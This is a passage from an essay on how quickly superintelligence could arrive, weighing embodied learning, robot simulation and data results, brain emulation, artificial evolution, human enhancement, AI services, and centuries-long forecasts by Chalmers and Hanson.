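Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet is mostly about how much experience a mind needs. He says human babies have always had other people around them, so evolution had no reason to build in what those people would teach. He concludes that we can't tell from feral children how much of our intelligence comes from outside, or whether a designer could build it in. Similarly, the visual part of the brain needs light in childhood to develop properly. But he thinks that if one in ten of our ancestors had grown up in total darkness, it would probably have evolved to develop without light, perhaps with a retina that sends the brain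 simple patterns of its own.

Yudkowsky also discusses AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Human Go masters learn from a vast record of past games and from stronger players. AlphaGo Zero had neither, and it surpassed every human player after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky thinks civilization also taught itself by a kind of self-play, since we didn't learn from aliens. He sees no strong reason why an AI couldn't learn to reason or do science this way.

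The comparison has a weakness, because Go, like chess, has exact rules and clear results that make it easy to practice. Human civilization developed without such rules, and people took thousands of years to correct their mistakes by seeing what happened in the physical world. An AI that teaches itself science also needs some way to find and correct its mistakes.

Yudkowsky's point about quantity is stronger. Chollet can show that a mind needs some experience, but it doesn't follow that it needs a lot, or that the learning takes three decades rather than three days. If an AI needed three days to learn to use an octopus's body, the octopus example would be correct, but the learning would barely slow progress.

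AI without a body has gone very far in abstract work. In 2026 OpenAI's models solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had been unable to answer since the 1930s. According to Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, they took 88 hours. So a machine can do at least one kind of intellectual work at the highest level without a childhood. The models had learned from text written by people with bodies, so they may have borrowed a lot of embodied experience, but if AI can borrow that experience by reading, it doesn't have to live through it.

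AI without a body is much weaker at other work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says that GPT-6 can solve problems like this one but can't be his video editor. He argues that current models lack some basic human learning abilities. A video editor works at a computer, so a robot body would not obviously help.

### A twenty-year upbringing

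The argument from embodied learning to the impossibility of superintelligence has roughly this form:

1. AI can become as capable as an adult human only by learning through a body among other people.
2. Nothing can speed up this learning.
3. Every AI therefore needs some minimum time, say 20 years, to become as capable as an adult.
4. Therefore AI can't become superintelligent.

The third statement follows from the first two, but the fourth doesn't follow from the third. If an upbringing takes 20 years, each generation takes at least that long, but progress can continue. Suppose engineers have to raise each design to adulthood before they know how to improve it. If each generation is 10 percent better than the last, ten generations take 200 years and multiply ability by about 2.6, and a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations, or 980 years. If each generation is twice as good as the last, a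 hundredfold gain takes seven generations, or 140 years.

These figures assume that the engineers learn nothing until a robot has grown up. They might be able to tell that a design is promising when the robot is five, and start on its successor 15 years early. They could also raise robots of 1,000 different designs at once and continue with the best. That would probably increase the gain from each generation, but it would not make generations shorter.

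The calculation also assumes that each robot starts from nothing, as a baby does. Engineers can copy software, which could save much more time. If a second robot can take over everything the first one learned, it starts with the abilities of an adult. But a new design may not be able to use all of its predecessor's knowledge, because its artificial neurons are arranged differently or its hands are different. It would then have to relearn part of it.

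Robots can also pool what they learn. A fleet of 1,000 that does so collects 20 robot-years of experience, as much as a 20-year upbringing, in about a week. But some lessons have to come in order. A child, for example, must learn to talk before it can learn from conversation. If two of the 20 years had to happen in sequence and the fleet could divide up the other 18, the whole upbringing would take about two years and a week.

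| How each new generation learns | Years for each later generation | Years for ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, starting from nothing | 20 | 200 |
| Alone, inheriting half of what the last one learned | 10 | 110 |
| Alone, inheriting nine-tenths | 2 | 38 |
| In a fleet of 1,000, starting from nothing | About 2 | About 20 |

In the two middle rows, the first generation still takes 20 years because it has no earlier generation to inherit from. A fleet whose robots also inherited from the previous generation would be faster than any case in the table.

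Social learning could be harder to divide up. If robots have to grow up among people, a fleet of 1,000 needs people willing to spend years with each robot, which would limit the fleet's size at first. This limit would matter less once grown robots could help raise new ones, which is one of the arrangements Chalmers suggests.

### What a ceiling argument would need

To turn this delay into a ceiling, a critic has to explain why learning would stop adding up. One possibility is that a mind designed for one kind of body can never adapt to another, which is how Chollet's octopus example might work. Yudkowsky illustrates the issue with two ways of predicting whether a coin will land heads. One predictor always puts the chance at 73 percent, whatever happens. The other uses Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for learning from past throws. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives this chance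 of heads on the next throw:

> (M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

Suppose the second predictor starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails, so it also begins at 73 percent. If the coin actually lands heads only 7 percent of the time, the first predictor never improves. The second's estimate falls to about 13 percent after 1,000 throws and to 7.7 percent after 10,000. Its built-in expectations slow its learning considerably but don't limit what it can learn.

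The argument for a limit on ability works only if AI resembles the fixed predictor. Yudkowsky allows that the part of the human brain that controls movement might be like that. But people can use the rest of their intelligence to learn to drive cars and fly airplanes, even though evolution didn't prepare them for either. He thinks they could also learn to operate an octopus-like robot from a console. In addition, AI developers can change the predictor, which a baby cannot do.

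Another possible premise is that learners can't copy embodied skills. Every robot would then start from scratch, and its skills would be lost when it wore out. People are in roughly this position, yet they have accumulated skills over thousands of years by teaching and writing. Machines can also copy what they learn exactly, although a skill can depend on the details of one body, and even two robot arms of the same model may differ slightly in their joints. GEN-1, a robot-control model from the startup Generalist AI, needs roughly one hour of data from a particular robot to adapt to a new task, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). Much of what it learned earlier therefore seems to carry over.

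A critic could say instead that AI that learns from people can't surpass them, because no learner can get beyond its teachers. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a similar problem with training data. While AI is below the level of the best people, developers can improve its data by recording experts or filtering out bad examples. Above that level, nobody has better examples to record, so AI has to produce its own. It could think about a problem for a long time and then train on the result. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it, because it is easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it.

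That reply works well for mathematics and games, but less well for skills whose results are hard to check. But the premise is also false of people, because students regularly outdo their teachers. If they didn't, no field would advance. A critic would have to explain why machines that can learn from people can't outdo them too.

Chollet gives a different reason for a ceiling, that the environment limits intelligence. A gifted person 10,000 years ago probably spoke one language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges. An AI with a superhuman brain in a human body today, he says, would likely be no more capable than a smart person of our time. If he is right, better brains alone will not produce superintelligence.

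Chollet's own example suggests that this ceiling can rise. People 10,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, but a richer culture has made people today far more capable. Chollet expects future AIs to contribute to civilization, and civilization to use them to make AI more capable. Each generation of AI would then develop in a richer environment than the last. How soon this leads to superintelligence depends on how quickly the environment improves, so the argument is about the speed of progress. Yudkowsky adds that an environment doesn't restrict all minds equally. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, yet humans still became much smarter than chimpanzees.

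Some knowledge, such as what it is like to lose a parent, may be fully available only to someone who has lived a human life. But superintelligence means outdoing people across nearly all intellectual work, and a machine could do that despite a few gaps. To rule out superintelligence on these grounds, a critic would have to show that a large share of intellectual work depends on this kind of knowledge, and that a machine can't get enough of it from what people have said and written.

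### Practicing in simulation

The 20-year figure assumes that embodied learning can't go faster, but roboticists have been trying to speed it up by training robots in simulation. The main obstacle is what they call the reality gap. A robot that works perfectly in simulation often fails in the real world, because the simulation is only an approximation. Winfield says from long experience that each additional 1 percent of accuracy raises the cost by far more than 1 percent, and he suspects that a perfect simulator would cost an infinite amount. This limits only what simulation can do by itself, since robots can make up the difference with practice in the real world.

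Training a robot may also not require an accurate simulation. Engineers can train it in thousands of slightly wrong ones, with different friction, weights and delays. A robot that copes with all of them has a good chance of coping with the real world too. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) used this method to teach humanoid robots to walk. Thousands of simulated robots trained at once on a single graphics card, walking over rough ground while being pushed repeatedly. After 15 minutes of training, the software could control two kinds of real humanoid, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1.

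In 15 minutes, 4,000 simulated robots would get a combined 1,000 hours of practice, even if they ran no faster than real time. Babies usually take about a year to learn to walk. So simulation can speed up embodied learning, at least for this skill. Seo and colleagues point out that engineers still have to try the result on a real robot, find out where the simulation was wrong and train again, so the method needs some real-world time, but very little.

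Simulation works for walking, flying and even backflips, but Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, calls it "notoriously unreliable" for manipulating objects. He explains that when a gripper touches something, the result depends on tiny changes in shape and on friction between microscopic surfaces, which are very difficult to measure. An error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water.

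Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) got further with manipulation a year later in *Zero-HLM*. They built a digital copy of a real room from smartphone pictures, then had a person steer a simulated humanoid through each of three tasks 15 times. Software varied these demonstrations by moving the robot and objects, and kept only the attempts that succeeded in simulation, between a quarter and a third of them. A real Unitree G1 then tried the tasks: putting a banana in a basket, picking up a hat from low down and placing it on a cabinet, and carrying a fruit basket to a stool while closing a cabinet door with its foot.

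| Training demonstrations for each task | Successes in 60 trials on the real robot |
|---|---|
| 100 real | 28 (46.7%) |
| 100 simulated | 26 (43.3%) |
| 800 simulated | 40 (66.7%) |
| 100 real and 800 simulated | 32 (53.3%) |

Simulated demonstrations were about as good as real ones in equal numbers, so the advantage of simulation came from having eight times as many. Adding real demonstrations to the 800 simulated ones unexpectedly made the robot perform worse, and a smaller experiment suggests that the images caused this. When Yang and colleagues mixed real and simulated demonstrations of picking up the banana, the robot succeeded in 6 of 10 trials. When they replaced the simulated images with real camera images but kept the simulated movements, it succeeded in all 10. The simulated movements apparently carried over to the real world better than the simulated images did.

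Training on simulated data also raised the robot's success rate from 23 to 69 percent in new layouts, with different starting points and objects. The simulated demonstrations included those layouts, while the real ones did not. The result therefore shows that simulation is a cheap way to prepare a robot for more situations, but not that the robot can handle situations missing from its training data.

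The robot also began with general training. Yang and colleagues used no real demonstrations of their three tasks for the simulation-only results, but they started from GR00T N1.7, a pretrained robot model. NVIDIA describes the training data of an earlier version, GR00T N1, as a pyramid, with a broad base of web data and human videos, a middle layer of synthetic data and a small top layer of data from real robots. So real-world experience probably still contributed, but developers had to collect it only once.

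AI was not yet good at producing this kind of training data. Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same starting demonstrations and full information about the simulation, and asked it to generate more. Robots trained on its demonstrations succeeded in 4 of 40 trials on the first two tasks. For the third task, the model produced no usable demonstrations in more than eight hours.

### The 100,000-year data gap

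If simulation can't supply everything, robots need a great deal of real experience. In August 2025, Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train a leading AI model. Training a robot requires video combined with a record of the robot's own movements, and the largest such dataset he knew of contained about one year of data. Many people and robots working together had collected it in less than a year. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would be available in 100,000 years.

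Goldberg accepts that more data and general learning methods will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and says the question is when. He doesn't expect it to take 100,000 years. That estimate assumes that data collection never speeds up and that a robot needs as much data as a language model.

The first assumption failed quickly. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation data from homes, warehouses and workplaces, or about 31 years of continuous recording. The company's *GEN-1* describes a successor trained on half a million hours, or about 57 years. The comparison with Goldberg's one year is loose, because he counts only data that includes a robot's motion commands. Even so, if the amount doubles every year from 57 years, it will reach 100,000 years of data in about 11 years, or in less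 than five and a half if it doubles every six months.

The second assumption is probably too pessimistic, since people learn from far less experience. A 20-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has had about 117,000 hours of experience. GEN-1 has trained on more than four times that many hours and is still far less capable than a 20-year-old, so it learns less from each hour. Developers can make up for this by collecting more hours of data or by improving how the model learns.

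GEN-1 does show how much long initial training can shorten later learning. The half million hours of training happened once, and a new task needs only about one more hour with the robot. This resembles the example of robots that inherit nine-tenths of what their predecessors learned, although GEN-1 inherits a much larger share. Robotics and Automation News reports that GEN-1 succeeds 99 percent of the time on certain tasks, compared with about 64 percent for the previous system, and works up to three times as fast.

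GEN-1's abilities are still narrow. Generalist AI says that the model doesn't solve all tasks and, according to The Robot Report, that some tasks need success rates above 99 percent to be useful. A 50-step job in which each step has a 99 percent chance of success succeeds from start to finish only about 60 percent of the time. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil predicts that by 2027 AI will be able to control robots well enough to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed.

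Robots could also learn by watching people. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear cameras on their heads, producing about 300 years of experience per job in four months. That could be enough for office work, but manual work is harder. Goldberg points out that YouTube already contains about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking, folding and stacking things. To learn from it, a robot would need the exact three-dimensional movement of the fingers, which is hard to work out from a flat picture, and he doesn't expect a solution in the foreseeable future.

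Goldberg proposes putting robots to work and learning from what they do. Robots that aren't yet general can start with a narrow job, and engineers can use conventional methods, such as explicit calculations of how an arm should move, to make them reliable enough to sell. The data they collect then helps them learn similar jobs. Waymo does this with its cars, and Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, does it with machines that sort packages. Over four years, these machines handled more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years' worth of data.

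At that pace, 100,000 years of data would take about 18,000 years to collect, and nearly all of it would be about packages. But 10,000 robots working 12 hours a day in different jobs would record 5,000 years of data annually. They would reach 100,000 years of data in two decades, and 100,000 robots would do so in two years.

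## Indirect routes to superintelligence

Superintelligence may arrive without an AI that rapidly redesigns itself. Researchers could copy a human brain into a computer, breed minds by artificial evolution, or make people more intelligent. Superintelligence might also come from a network of people and machines, or from a large collection of specialized AI services.

Not all of these indirect routes are slow. Copying a brain could take decades of laboratory work, but once one copy worked, its developers could make many more and perhaps run them faster than a living brain.

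| Route | What goes in | Main cause of delay | Pace once it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | Brain tissue, recordings of neurons, computing power | Laboratory work and missing knowledge | Could be fast, because software can be copied |
| Artificial evolution | Computing power, energy, a test of intelligence | The number of trials | Could be fast, for the same reason |
| Biological enhancement | Genetics, medicine, education | Children take two decades to grow up | Slow, unless enhanced people find a faster route |
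| Networks of people and machines | People, software, communications | The speed of people and institutions | Gradual while people do much of the work |
| AI services | Many specialized AI systems | The number of different tasks | Could be fast if services build new services |

*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, includes the argument that having several routes makes it more likely that one will succeed. If these five routes were independent and each had a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 67 percent. But most of them need cheap computing, and a long war or economic collapse could stop them all. If the routes always failed together, the chance would be only 20 percent.

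### Copying a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces what happens inside a brain, from a simulation, which only has to produce the same behavior. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style. If asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer, while an emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

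To build an emulation, researchers record neurons firing in living animals. They also preserve a dead brain, image it in thin layers and trace the connections between its neurons. They then write equations for the neurons and use both kinds of data to set the connection strengths and other parameters. Finally, they connect the model to a real or simulated body and compare its behavior with the animal's.

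| Brain | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded individually at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All, in about ten worms | About half |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | All | Tens of thousands |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Imaged, with checking under way in 2025 | About 80% |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% | About 1% |
| Human | 86 billion | About a millionth | Tiny samples, in hospital patients |

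In September 2026 an international team published the first map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord that controls its legs. The map contains 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections, and seven electron microscopes ran for a year to produce the images, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* reports that mapping just one cubic millimeter of mouse brain took more than 150 scientists over seven years.

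Mapping is getting much cheaper. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimated that just correcting the errors in an automatically traced mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years. Google has since released a tracing tool that cuts this work about 80-fold, which would leave 1,250 person-years if the saving held for the whole brain. Other researchers have learned to swell brain tissue until an ordinary light microscope can show its connections. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, says he once found brain emulation absurd but now thinks a project could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million.

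A wiring map alone is not enough to make a brain work. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a model of 139,255 fly neurons controlling a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. But according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model can't form memories because it has no rules for changing its connections. That is a serious problem for this route to superintelligence, because doing research requires learning.

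Filling this gap may be harder than mapping the wiring. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 analysis, points out that the methods that show individual connections clearly also destroy the tissue, so researchers can't watch the same connection change over several days. They could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and examine each one afterward, but the cells take one to three months to mature. Nobody knows how many measurements they would need. A million might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

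Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a fly or a small fish could arrive in three to eight years. He suggests the 2030s for a mouse and the late 2040s for a human, though the human emulation could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. Even the latest of those dates is sooner than Chalmers assumes, since he allows two centuries for the brain itself. Schons doubts that AI will shorten the work much, because it involves dozens of steps that must happen in order, and many depend on the speed of chemical reactions.

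The analysis of emulation and the AI transition gives a much shorter minimum. It estimates that even with superintelligent AI and about $10 billion of equipment, the work would still take six months at the very best and probably more than a year. That suggests most of the decades in Schons's estimate are due to a lack of knowledge, money and people. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem. But the faster estimate assumes that superintelligence already exists, so it doesn't show that emulation could produce it quickly.

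### From one emulation to superintelligence

An emulated researcher would be only as capable as the original, and a rough copy might be much less so. Carl Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, lists three advantages of software that could make up the difference: people can copy it, edit it, and run it faster on faster hardware.

Simulating a human brain at high speed is difficult. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. The researchers also had to guess at the wiring from an MRI scan, and they gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth as many connections as a real neuron has.

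*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a more realistic emulation would need about 20,000 NVIDIA H100 chips to run at normal speed. It would have to update its neurons every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and all the chips would have to finish one update before any could start the next. The calculations for each update take about 11 microseconds, so the emulation could run only about nine times faster than a brain even if the chips could exchange signals instantly. With communication time included, the estimated limit is about five times.

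At five times human speed, emulations of the Manhattan Project's scientists would need a year to do five years of work, whereas Chalmers imagined it taking one second. Each copy would also need a lot of computing power. The analysis uses a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2026, enough to run 2,000 emulations if the chips did nothing else. Together, those emulations would do as much thinking as 10,000 people.

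At $2 per chip per hour, one hour of thinking would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior employee. This obstacle is temporary if computing keeps getting cheaper. If its price halved every two and a half years, the emulation would cost the same as the employee in about 13 years. The speed limit also depends on present hardware, and engineers might design chips that suit brain emulation better.

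Editing could matter more, because it could improve the quality of thought as well as the quantity. Researchers could change a copy's memory or learning rules and test it within days, without waiting for a child to grow up. Most changes would probably do harm, since even common drugs can disrupt memory and alter personality, but one successful change could go into every later copy. Researchers would also face a grave moral problem if the copies were conscious.

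Brain emulation could begin slowly and then lead to rapid progress, but it could also come too late to matter. According to the analysis, other kinds of AI will probably reach the human level first and do intellectual work far more cheaply. Emulation is therefore most important as a fallback in case other AI research stalls for decades.

### Winfield's energy bill for artificial evolution

Artificial evolution starts with a population of simple candidate minds and a test of their abilities. A program tests each mind, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats this with the new generation. Nobody has to understand how intelligence works. If the minds reached human level, developers could continue with harder tests.

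Winfield estimates what this would cost in energy with a short formula:

> E = g × p × e

Here g is the number of generations, p is the number of candidates in each, and e is the energy needed to simulate and test one candidate. Winfield puts e at about 0.1 exajoules (1 exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules) for a candidate as complex as a human brain. He then multiplies by a million to account for the generations, the populations, other species that evolve alongside, and failed runs, which gives 100,000 exajoules. People used about 539 exajoules in 2010, so the project would take 186 years of energy use at that rate, which he rounds to 200.

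Each part of the estimate is uncertain. Winfield doesn't say how long a test lasts. His figures imply that one simulated brain would draw between 25 megawatts and 2.5 gigawatts, so 0.1 exajoules would run it for 127 years at the lowest power or 15 months at the highest. The newer estimate of 20,000 chips suggests the lower end of that range. If each chip and its share of the data center drew 1.4 kilowatts, an emulation would need 28 megawatts, and a 20-year upbringing would use less than a fifth of Winfield's 0.1 exajoules.

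He also assumes that every candidate takes as much computation to test as a human-level one, although most would be much simpler. If the computation per test instead started a trillion times lower and rose by the same percentage each generation until it reached the human level, the total would fall about 28-fold.

However, the multiplier of a million could be far too low. A thousand generations of a thousand candidates would account for all of it, without counting other species or failed runs. Winfield himself calls the figure very optimistic.

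| Assumptions | Total energy (exajoules) | Years of 2010 energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Winfield's estimate | 100,000 | 186 |
| A million tests of 20 years each, at 28 megawatts | 17,700 | 33 |
| Winfield's estimate, with costs that rise steadily over the generations | 3,600 | 7 |
| A million tests of one year each, at 28 megawatts | 880 | 1.6 |
| Winfield's estimate, with a billion tests | 100 million | 186,000 |

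Winfield also tried to estimate how much energy natural evolution used to produce humans. His lower bound, based on the food energy of seven ancestral species, is about 8,000 exajoules. His upper bound, based on all the sunlight available to living things, is 5.7 trillion exajoules. This range is so wide that it is almost no help in checking estimates of the energy artificial evolution would need.

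The estimate also assumes that human-level AI needs as many neurons and connections as a human brain, which Winfield says is "almost certainly not a safe assumption". It treats the efficiency of computers as fixed, too. If computers did a thousand times more work per joule, which takes ten doublings, his original total would fall to about ten weeks of 2010 energy use. His argument is therefore a good reason not to expect artificial evolution to work soon, but it doesn't establish a limit on what it could eventually produce.

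### Evolution's success rate

Chalmers found it encouraging that blind evolution has already produced intelligence once. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that an observer selection effect weakens this reasoning. Intelligent observers can exist only where intelligence has evolved, so they will always see that evolution succeeded on their own planet, even if it failed on nearly every other.

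Whether intelligence evolves on one in ten Earth-like planets or one in ten billion, a large enough universe would contain intelligent beings. We therefore can't infer the rate directly from our own existence. Winfield's multiplier has to cover failed runs, so if evolution usually fails to produce intelligence, a million tests would be far too few.

Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to a possible solution, the self-indication assumption, which says we should give more weight to theories on which more observers exist. In the example, intelligence evolves a billion times more often in the first case, so under this assumption our existence would strongly favor that case. But the assumption is controversial because it favors any theory that predicts a huge number of observers, however weak the other evidence for that theory.

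Octopuses evolved considerable intelligence separately from our ancestors, and observer selection can't explain it, since we could exist without octopuses. This suggests that evolution can produce some intelligence fairly easily. It is much weaker evidence about the last step to the human level, which octopuses have not taken.

Chalmers accepts that these doubts weaken the argument from evolution and relies mainly on brain emulation instead. He adds that artificial evolution doesn't have to repeat natural history. Developers could, for example, skip most of the early stages by starting from a working model of a fly's brain or from an existing AI system.

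### Making people more intelligent

Biological enhancement would use genetics, medicine or better childhood conditions to raise human intelligence. Parents who use in vitro fertilization, for example, could choose the embryo whose genes predict the highest test scores. If each 30-year generation gained five IQ points this way, the gain after 300 years would be 50 points.

Biologists could shorten the process if they learned to breed several generations of human cells in the laboratory before any child was born. They would still have to wait about 20 years to see how the children turned out as adults. Genetic predictions are also based on people alive today, so they could fail for combinations of genes that no living person has. But enhanced people might be better at building AI, so they could help bring about superintelligence without being superintelligent themselves.

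Even without any such program, IQ scores in rich countries rose by about three points a decade for most of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. The economist Robin Hanson cited it in his commentary on Chalmers. He argued that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant, because ordinary growth in human intelligence and culture would lead to superintelligence anyway.

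Chalmers replied that Hanson had overlooked the time this would take. At three points a decade, the gain over 300 years would be 90 points. Chalmers thinks that would at best make people smarter than today's smartest human (AI+), but not superintelligent (AI++).

The arithmetic supports him. With 90 extra points, the average person would score 190 on today's scale, six standard deviations above the present average. If scores follow a bell curve that far out, only about one person in a billion reaches that level now. A population like that would be remarkable, but its average member would only match the few most intelligent people alive today. The trend also may not last, since scores have stopped rising or begun to fall in several rich countries.

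Hanson's stronger argument is about culture. He cares about what civilization as a whole can do, and says that for many mental tasks we are already as far beyond our ancestors of 100,000 years ago as they were beyond a mouse. Chalmers accepts that cultural growth may be more powerful than the Flynn effect. But he sees little reason to expect another increase as large as the one since those ancestors within centuries, and says Hanson gives no argument for such an enormous speed-up.

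Hanson points to a pattern in past growth. By his figures, the human population doubled roughly every 100,000 years among foragers and every 1,000 years among farmers, while the industrial economy has doubled about every 15 years. Another speedup of similar size would make the economy double every few months. But two past speedups are weak evidence for a third, and an economy that doubled every few months would not be an example of slow progress.

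Even without another jump, an economy that doubled every 15 years would be about a million times larger after 300 years. The effect on civilization's intelligence would depend on whether the growth came from better thinking or just from more factories and computers.

Chalmers's reply therefore counts against versions of slow arrival that depend on people improving at their present rate. People might eventually reach superintelligence that way, as he allows, but probably not within centuries if the standard is AI++. His reply doesn't affect versions in which machines also improve, and it is weaker if the standard is lower. A society full of people as capable as today's best could outperform any present group of researchers in nearly every field, and some would call that superintelligence.

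### A network of people and machines

Heylighen, who compared an isolated AI to a brain in a vat, expects superhuman intelligence to come from the worldwide network of people, computers and the equipment they control, which he calls the global brain. A problem can pass from one person or program to another until it reaches someone who can solve it. People return to the sources and partners that proved useful, so the best connections grow stronger, somewhat like connections between neurons.

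A network of people already has bodies and surroundings through its members, and it can start work immediately. A group of specialists can design an airliner that none of them could design alone, and better software can help them find one another, share results and catch mistakes.

Adding people helps most when their mistakes are independent. Suppose each person's estimate of some quantity is typically off by 10. The average of 100 independent estimates would typically be off by only 1. But if people read the same sources and share some mistakes, with a correlation of 0.25 between their errors, the average would still be off by about 5. Adding a million more people would barely improve it, so to do much better the network would need new evidence or members who think differently.

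Coordination is another limit. Ten people can form 45 pairs, while 1,000 people can form almost half a million, so a large group can't work by having everyone talk to everyone else. It needs managers, rules and standards, and those can take years to change. People also read and make decisions at human speed. By the bottleneck formula, if they kept doing half the work, the network could never run more than twice as fast, however fast its machines became.

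These reasons to expect slow progress apply only while people do much of the work. If machines took over most of it, the network could speed up greatly, and its intelligence would depend mainly on the AI inside it.

It is also hard to say when a network would count as superintelligent. A large university already outperforms any single person at most intellectual work, but nobody calls it a superintelligence. A fairer test would compare the network with today's best human organizations, working on the same problems for the same length of time.

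### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a route that relies less on people. He objected that studies of superintelligence usually imagine a single mind pursuing its own goals, and proposed looking instead at how developers produce AI systems and what tasks they perform. One AI service might translate languages and another diagnose diseases. Developers would keep adding services until together they could do any task that people do.

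Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services. In EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), a record of his talk, he says "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in "artificial general intelligence". The collection is general even if no single system in it is. It can include agents that plan and act, but they are products like any other, and the other services don't depend on them.

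This route could be slow because there are so many tasks to automate. If people do 10,000 distinct kinds of intellectual work and developers automate 200 of them a year, automating them all would take 50 years. Some tasks would be much harder than others, and the last few might delay all the work that depends on them.

But developing AI is one of the tasks. Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary of Drexler's report, explains that services could automate AI research and so cause an intelligence explosion before any single general agent existed. If the pace in the example started at 200 tasks a year but doubled every two years, the services would cover all 10,000 in a little over eight years. Drexler has called services "the short path" to superintelligence. His route is indirect because no single system has to redesign itself, but the services as a group can still improve quickly.

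A collection of AI services, each superhuman at its own task, might not produce superhuman results when the tasks have to fit together. Separate services might analyze patients' records, design drugs and plan trials, but someone would still have to notice if they were studying the wrong disease. Developers could build a service for setting priorities too, but AI is still bad at open-ended work such as choosing problems.

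Drexler revisited his report in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* and judged that its general model fitted reality quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. One language model can translate, write code and summarize research, so developers don't have to build a separate system for each task. This makes a comprehensive collection easier to assemble and weakens the assumption that automating 10,000 kinds of work would take 10,000 separate projects.

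## Estimates that run to centuries, and how they have fared

Chalmers and Hanson have both given estimates of the time to human-level AI that run to centuries. Chalmers added up rough allowances for the work of emulating a brain, while Hanson asked researchers how far their fields had come. Both expected change to be much faster once AI reached the human level.

### Chalmers's three centuries

Chalmers made his estimate in 2012, in reply to a critic who thought the brain might be too complex to emulate soon. He thought scientists would be able to simulate individual brain cells, their connections and how those connections change by the end of this century. He allowed a second century for whatever else matters to intelligence, inside the neurons or in the brain's overall layout, and a third for embodiment. That puts human-level AI at about 2300. He conceded that such estimates "are not science"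 but thought them reasonable.

Chalmers gives no calculation for any of the three centuries. They are a safety margin, and he says he relied on the long period to make his premises more plausible. He knew that Bostrom and a colleague thought brain emulation might take only decades, but he was a little skeptical. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander had argued that existing AI showed that human-level AI was far off. Chalmers replied that the distance might cast doubt on predictions of years, and perhaps of decades, but not of centuries.

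Because 2030 is also "within centuries", an early arrival would not prove Chalmers wrong, and his figure is not evidence that AI will take that long. The three stages could also overlap. Eon Systems connected its fly model to a simulated body without waiting for a full account of the fly's neurons. If each problem took a century and researchers worked on all three at once, they would need one century instead of three.

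### Hanson's question to researchers

Hanson did try to measure the pace of progress. He worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he returned to a conference on uncertainty in AI. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson (2012) guessed that research on probability had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human abilities in 20 years, without noticeably speeding up. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 27 percent of its sentences as true and 8 percent as describing something important in the video.

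Over the next five years he put the same question to researchers he met at other events. Dividing the time spent by the share of the distance covered turns an answer into a forecast, assuming progress continues at the same rate. If 20 years covered 10 percent of the distance, the whole distance takes 200 years, and 180 are left. If they covered 5 percent, it takes 400 years, and 380 are left.

| Researcher and field | Year asked | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at a constant rate | Change in pace |
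|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | 380 | None |
| Murray Shanahan, knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | 180 | None |
| Claire Cardie, natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | 80 | No answer recorded |
| Wendy Hall, computer-assisted training | 2013 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | No answer recorded |
| Aaron Dollar, robotic grasping | 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | Faster |
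| Henry Kautz, language | 2016 | 10% | 180 | Faster in the last five years |
| Thore Husfeldt, explanations people can understand | 2017 | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 | No answer recorded |

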